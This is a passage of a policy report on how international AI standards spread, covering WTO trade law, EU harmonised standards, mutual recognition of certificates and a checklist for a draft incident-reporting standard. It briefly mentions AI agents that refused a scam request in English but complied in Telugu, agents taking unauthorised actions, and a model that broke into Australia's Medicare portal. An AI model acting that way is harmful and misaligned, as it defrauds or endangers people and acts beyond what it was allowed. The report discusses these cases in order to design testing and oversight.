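A duty to respond to safety recommendations doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Under Annex 13, the duty binds countries but not ICAO itself, and the French recommendations after flight 447 had not led to an aircraft tracking standard by the time MH370 disappeared. ICAO now keeps a public database of recommendations of global concern and the responses to them. A similar database for AI would at least let investigators of a later incident see what earlier investigators had recommended and who had rejected it.

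## What leads other jurisdictions to adopt a standard

ICAO's treaty lets it bind a member state that stays silent, but an SC 42 standard has an effect in a country only if someone there decides to use it. A standards body, a legislator, a regulator or a company's purchasing manager might make that decision, and people call it "adoption" in every case.

| Meaning of adoption | Who decides | Example | What it leaves open |
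|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the standard nationally | The national standards body | BS EN 18286 in Britain | Whether anyone has to follow it |
| Citing it in law | A legislator or regulator | The EU's citation of EN 18286 | Whether companies use it or comply another way |
| Using it | Companies, often at a customer's request | Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether daily practice matches the paperwork |
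| Accepting foreign certificates | A regulator or public buyer | Common Criteria certificates for security products | Whether the accepting country would have reached the same verdict |

National publication of a standard is the weakest evidence of a country's intentions. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition of EN 18286 on 23 July, although the AI Act is not British law. BSI still belongs to CEN, and the cover of the draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), states that members must follow CEN's rules on giving a European standard national status. British companies that sell to the EU will also want the text.

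A national edition can also be identical to the international standard or modified. China published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 as GB/T 45081, without technical changes. If a modified edition changes even just the definition of an incident, the country's reports will no longer combine properly with other countries' reports.

### What trade law requires

Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must use relevant international standards, including those about to be completed, "as a basis for" their mandatory product rules. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Governments also benefit from complying because, under Article 2.5, a rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complaining country would have to rebut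 that presumption.

A dispute over tinned fish shows how much force this can have. European law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru sold a related Pacific fish, and a Codex standard allowed sellers to call it sardines if they added, for example, the country or species. Peru complained and won. The 2002 ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body settled several points that would also apply to an AI standard:

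- A standard can count without consensus. One that passed as narrowly as Codex's limits for ractopamine would still qualify.
- A national rule that contradicts the standard does not use it as a basis, and a government can't select only the relevant parts it likes.
- Older laws get no exemption, so a new standard can put pressure on rules already in force.
- The complaining country must prove that the standard is effective and appropriate. The original panel had placed this burden on Europe, and the Appellate Body reversed that finding, as InforMEA's summary notes.

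Peru met the burden. Europe had argued that its consumers associated "sardines" with only one species, but the evidence did not establish this for most member states. In 2003 the EU changed its rule to let sellers use the name together with the fish's scientific name. National test data could serve as similar evidence in an AI dispute. A government would have a good reason to depart from a standard if it could show that the standard's test misses failures in its own language.

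A standard's legal weight under WTO rules also depends on which body wrote it. In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers agreed six principles for international standards bodies: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The Appellate Body drew on them in a 2012 dispute about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It held that the standard Mexico relied on did not come from an international standardising body, because countries could join that body only by invitation. SC 42 would probably pass this test, but the Network, which has ten members, probably wouldn't, so its testing guidance would gain this legal weight only if an open body turned it into a standard.

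It is also unclear how much AI the agreement covers. Its definitions are limited to products and related processes. AI inside a medical scanner is part of a product, but a chatbot on a foreign server looks more like a service. Services come under a separate agreement, which has a much weaker duty to take account of international standards. Locks (2023) maps eight WTO agreements and negotiations that relate to AI and other digital products. da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, observes that WTO discussions of the subject have focused mostly on e-commerce. BSA, a software industry group, has drafted provisions on standards for digital services that governments could put into trade agreements. Even for products, a duty to report incidents may not count as a product rule, because it governs what a company does after the sale.

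Enforcement has weakened as well. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case can therefore leave it unresolved by appealing, unless it has joined the substitute appeal arrangement that the EU, China and some others use.

### What companies gain from following a standard

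A law that sets out only principles leaves companies guessing what will satisfy the authorities. CEP's *Technical Standards in Services and Trade Governance* argues that standards can reduce this uncertainty, provided the bodies enforcing the law accept them. The EU's presumption of conformity builds that acceptance into the law by shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

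ISO and IEC already had an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, when the EU needed one for the AI Act. The EU prefers international standards where they fit, and CEN can adopt an ISO text in full. But the Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard. BSI (2026) found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 contains the compliance strategy Article 17 of the Act requires.

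The standards and the Act also differ more fundamentally, in what they protect. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's scientists at the Joint Research Centre, explains that ISO and IEC's AI work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. For example, a company that uses AI to sort job applications could reduce its own risk by buying insurance against lawsuits, but that wouldn't help an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects. The Joint Research Centre adds that a document containing only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity, because it sets no requirements to conform to.

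According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024), JTC 21 cited the European context when it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC.

A jurisdiction can use an international standard to support its law when the two have the same aims. The EU uses ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, with a European annex that links its clauses to legal requirements. ISO 14971 already addressed harm to patients and other people. An SC 42 committee would have a better chance of seeing its AI standards used this way in Europe if it wrote requirements about harm to people from the start.

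### Where the European standards stand

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and the later one set in the request's 2025 update. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the later deadline as August 2025, while the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives it as August 2026.

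EN 18286 is the only one of these standards with legal effect so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others were still in development a week later.

The delay in standards led the EU to amend the law. The amending regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the first of them to December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear.

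The timetable for the risk management standard, EN 18228, is tight. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German enquiry on EN 18228 opened on 11 September 2026. At the same pace, the Commission would cite it around September 2027, leaving companies less than three months to put it into practice before the first duties begin. Companies that sell a system before that date can largely avoid the duties for it unless they later change its design significantly, so some may prefer to launch early without applying the standard.

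National institutes mostly test general-purpose models, and the EU has not yet requested any standards for these models. The Code of Practice serves in place of standards, but it can't give a presumption of conformity. According to the Joint Research Centre, the standards for high-risk systems should still cover systems that contain a general-purpose model. For now, that is probably the easiest way for institutes' test results to influence a European standard with legal effect.

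### Accepting another country's tests

A company gains much less from a common standard if it has to repeat every test in every country. Laboratory accreditation was designed to prevent this repeated testing. An accreditation body, usually one per country, sends assessors to check a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, which covers areas such as staff competence, methods, uncertainty and performance in proficiency tests. These bodies also assess one another, and those that pass recognise each other's accreditations. The system covers more than 100 economies.

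Regulators don't have to accept an accredited laboratory's results, however. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's testing in several sectors, including electrical safety. But the American workplace safety agency insisted on assessing European laboratories itself, and the EU suspended the electrical safety part of the agreement in 2003. Accreditation also shows only that a laboratory can carry out a test properly, not that the test measures anything useful.

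The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which began in the late 1990s, goes further because governments back the certificates. A firewall maker, for example, pays a licensed laboratory to examine its product against the Common Criteria, a security standard published as ISO/IEC 15408. A government-backed certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept. Some members accept certificates without issuing their own.

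The standard has seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4. But makers had a lot of freedom to choose which security claims the laboratory examined, so two firewalls at level 4 might have passed quite different tests. The evaluations were also slow and expensive, and the deeper ones depended heavily on the laboratory's skill.

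In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. They now give the fullest recognition to products tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and test activities that experts from several countries agreed for one type of product. For other products they recognise certificates only up to level 2. Some European countries kept a separate arrangement for higher levels. The change made certificates easier to compare, but a buyer who needs a more demanding evaluation may have to pay for it again.

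AI institutes could begin with a similarly narrow scope. An automated test with fixed questions and scoring is a reasonable candidate for recognition once several institutes have shown that they get the same result. The results of open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards depend much more on who is trying. Judge models and people often disagreed in the Vancouver exercise, which suggests that even the automated tests would need more work first.

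A yearly certificate for an AI model also goes out of date quickly, because models now update weekly, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. A certificate for a company's management system stays current longer because it doesn't refer to a particular model, but for the same reason it reveals little about how any model behaves. SC 42 published requirements for the bodies that issue management system certificates, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025. Guidance on designing schemes to assess AI systems themselves, ISO/IEC 42007, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

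### Who can afford to take part

Countries probably adopt a standard more readily if their experts helped to write it, since those experts can explain it at home and have already removed provisions that would not work there. But taking part is expensive. In January 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) told a meeting of European standards officials that only "professional" standardisers could afford it. Votes on European standards go through 34 national members, and the confederation doesn't have 34 experts to send. It can submit a formal opinion, but considers this a weak right.

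Efforts to speed up standards drafting can make it harder for newcomers to take part. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group of already active experts, meant to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This was a sensible way to save time, but it made that a poor time for anyone new to join.

Small countries can take part in standards work if they give it priority. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, lists 28 national delegates for AI standards. Poorer countries are more visible at the ITU. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 national delegations at the June meeting of the ITU's security group came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, including 17 from Sub-Saharan Africa. A testing standard that SC 42 and the ITU developed together might therefore reach more governments,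 though coordinating two organisations would slow its development.

Buying the standards also costs money. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80 and the draft of EN 18228 from €173.40. Ten standards at about €150 each would cost €1,500, which is little for a ministry compared with an expert's salary but a bigger obstacle for a small charity or a student. ISO and IEC depend partly on income from selling standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, calls for easier public access and funding to help smaller groups take part.

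A country can adopt a standard without helping to write it. Many countries outside the Basel Committee have adopted its banking rules, partly because investors and lenders look for them.

A country without a testing institute could accept certificates without issuing any, as some Common Criteria members do. It would still need local evidence, because a foreign certificate based on English tests could wrongly suggest that a model is safe in the local language. In the Vancouver exercise, both agents refused a scam request in English but complied in Telugu. Translating a few hundred tasks and training some local graders would cost far less than building an institute, and the country could send the results to whoever certifies the model.

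### One method with different limits

A standard can fit different legal systems if it sets common definitions and test methods and leaves the limits to each country. Drink-driving laws already work this way. Police measure blood alcohol in much the same way everywhere, but the legal limit is 0.02% in Sweden and 0.08% in most American states. The difference causes little confusion because both the measurements and the limits are public.

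Even agreeing on common definitions for AI would take some work. According to the ITU, the vocabularies of ISO, NIST, the OECD and others overlap only partly, and translating between them is slow and error-prone. The ITU suggests mapping the terms into one open glossary that standards bodies could check.

If a standard lets each country set its own pass limit, countries may appear to agree when they don't. Suppose two countries adopt the same test for unauthorised actions by AI agents. Country A allows one unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks, and country B allows one per 1,000. An agent that acts without authorisation once in 3,000 tasks fails in A and passes in B, yet its maker can advertise in both countries that it passed the international test.

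According to DIN's description, the European draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two competitors could therefore both follow it and accept very different risks.

This objection is a good reason to publish the limits, but a weaker reason to avoid common methods. If every certificate had to state the measured rate, the limit and who chose it, a reader in jurisdiction A could see that a certificate from jurisdiction B would not be enough in A. Governments could also see how much their limits differ, which they could not do if each used its own test.

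Some disagreements between countries are about legal rights as well as numbers. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* emphasises that the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. A standard can define how to measure whether a hiring system rejects women more often than men, but each country's law determines when such a difference is illegal discrimination. A clause that set one legal test for every country would make the whole standard harder to adopt.

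### If the United States or China stays out

A standard required in a large market can spread to countries that never adopted it. An EU law made USB-C, an IEC standard, the common charging port for phones from the end of 2024. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, although the United States had no such law. Apple presumably did this because making two versions was not worth the cost.

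Software is easier to vary by jurisdiction. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, it initially allowed them only there. An AI developer could likewise run additional safeguards only for European users. Separating users this way is not always practical. In June 2026 a US government directive told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports.

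A large country can also back a rival standard. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. It shelved the plan the following year after American objections, and in 2006 ISO and IEC members rejected WAPI as an international standard. The existing international standard remained in use, but China later required manufacturers to support WAPI as well in phones with Wi-Fi.

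Neither the United States nor China signed September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models or the Paris Call, but both could adopt an SC 42 standard. A 1995 US law directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, so an agency could write one into a purchasing contract without the government endorsing any global framework. China has already published ISO/IEC 42001 domestically.

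If the United States and China both stayed out, other countries could still use the standard to compare products, choose what to buy and combine their own incident reports. They could also require a local company that builds on a Chinese open-weight model to test the finished system, even if the original developer had done no such testing. But they would have much less influence over what happens inside American and Chinese laboratories. For example, OpenAI never planned to sell the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so a threat to keep it off the market would have had no effect.

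### How earlier standards spread

The best evidence comes from management standards, because researchers can count certificates by country. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) studied the spread of the ISO 9000 quality standards in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. Governments, foreign multinationals and trade ties between countries were important in spreading them. Prakash and Potoski (2006) examined ISO 14001, on environmental management, in 108 countries. Trade encouraged companies to adopt the standard when it was already common in their country's main export markets.

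These results suggest that European customers could spread an AI standard abroad through their suppliers. A Kenyan company that sells recruitment software to a German employer might need to follow EN 18286 whatever Kenya's government decides. But certificates may overstate the effect. Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed certified companies in China and found that how thoroughly they applied ISO 9000 depended partly on whether customers monitored them.

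No comparable study of AI standards seems to exist yet. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations, including the AI companies Mistral and Helsing, about how they were dealing with the planned standards. Such interviews can reveal obstacles, but the standards were still drafts, so nobody could measure whether companies used them.

### A checklist for a draft standard

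The last column applies the questions to ISO/IEC 25870, the draft on incident reports, as of December 2026.

| Question | Good sign | ISO/IEC 25870 |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of adoption do its supporters want? | They name the decision and who makes it | Mainly use by regulators and databases |
| Can every country join the body that writes it? | Membership is open | Yes, through national standards bodies |
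| Does a law need it? | A regulator has asked for it or plans to cite it | Several laws require incident reports, but none depends on this text |
| Does it protect what that law protects? | It addresses harm to people | Yes, and it includes near misses |
| Does a rival text exist? | The committees share a draft or test cases | ETSI has its own process, with the same OECD origin |
| Do users in different countries get the same result? | A published trial shows agreement | No such trial seems to exist yet |
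| Can a country without a testing institute use it? | It needs little equipment or staff | Yes, a form is much cheaper than a laboratory |
| Are nationally chosen limits visible? | Reports state the limit and who set it | National law sets deadlines and thresholds, so each report should name its rule |
| What happens if the United States or China stays out? | It still helps the countries that use it | They could still combine their own reports |
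| Can it keep up with AI? | A smaller group can update the details | Doubtful if the category codes wait for a five-year revision |

A draft standard can still be adopted despite a poor answer to one question. ISO 9001 spread widely because customers asked for it, although most countries' laws never required it. If no law depends on a draft and no customer wants it, it is much less likely to be adopted, however good its test data.
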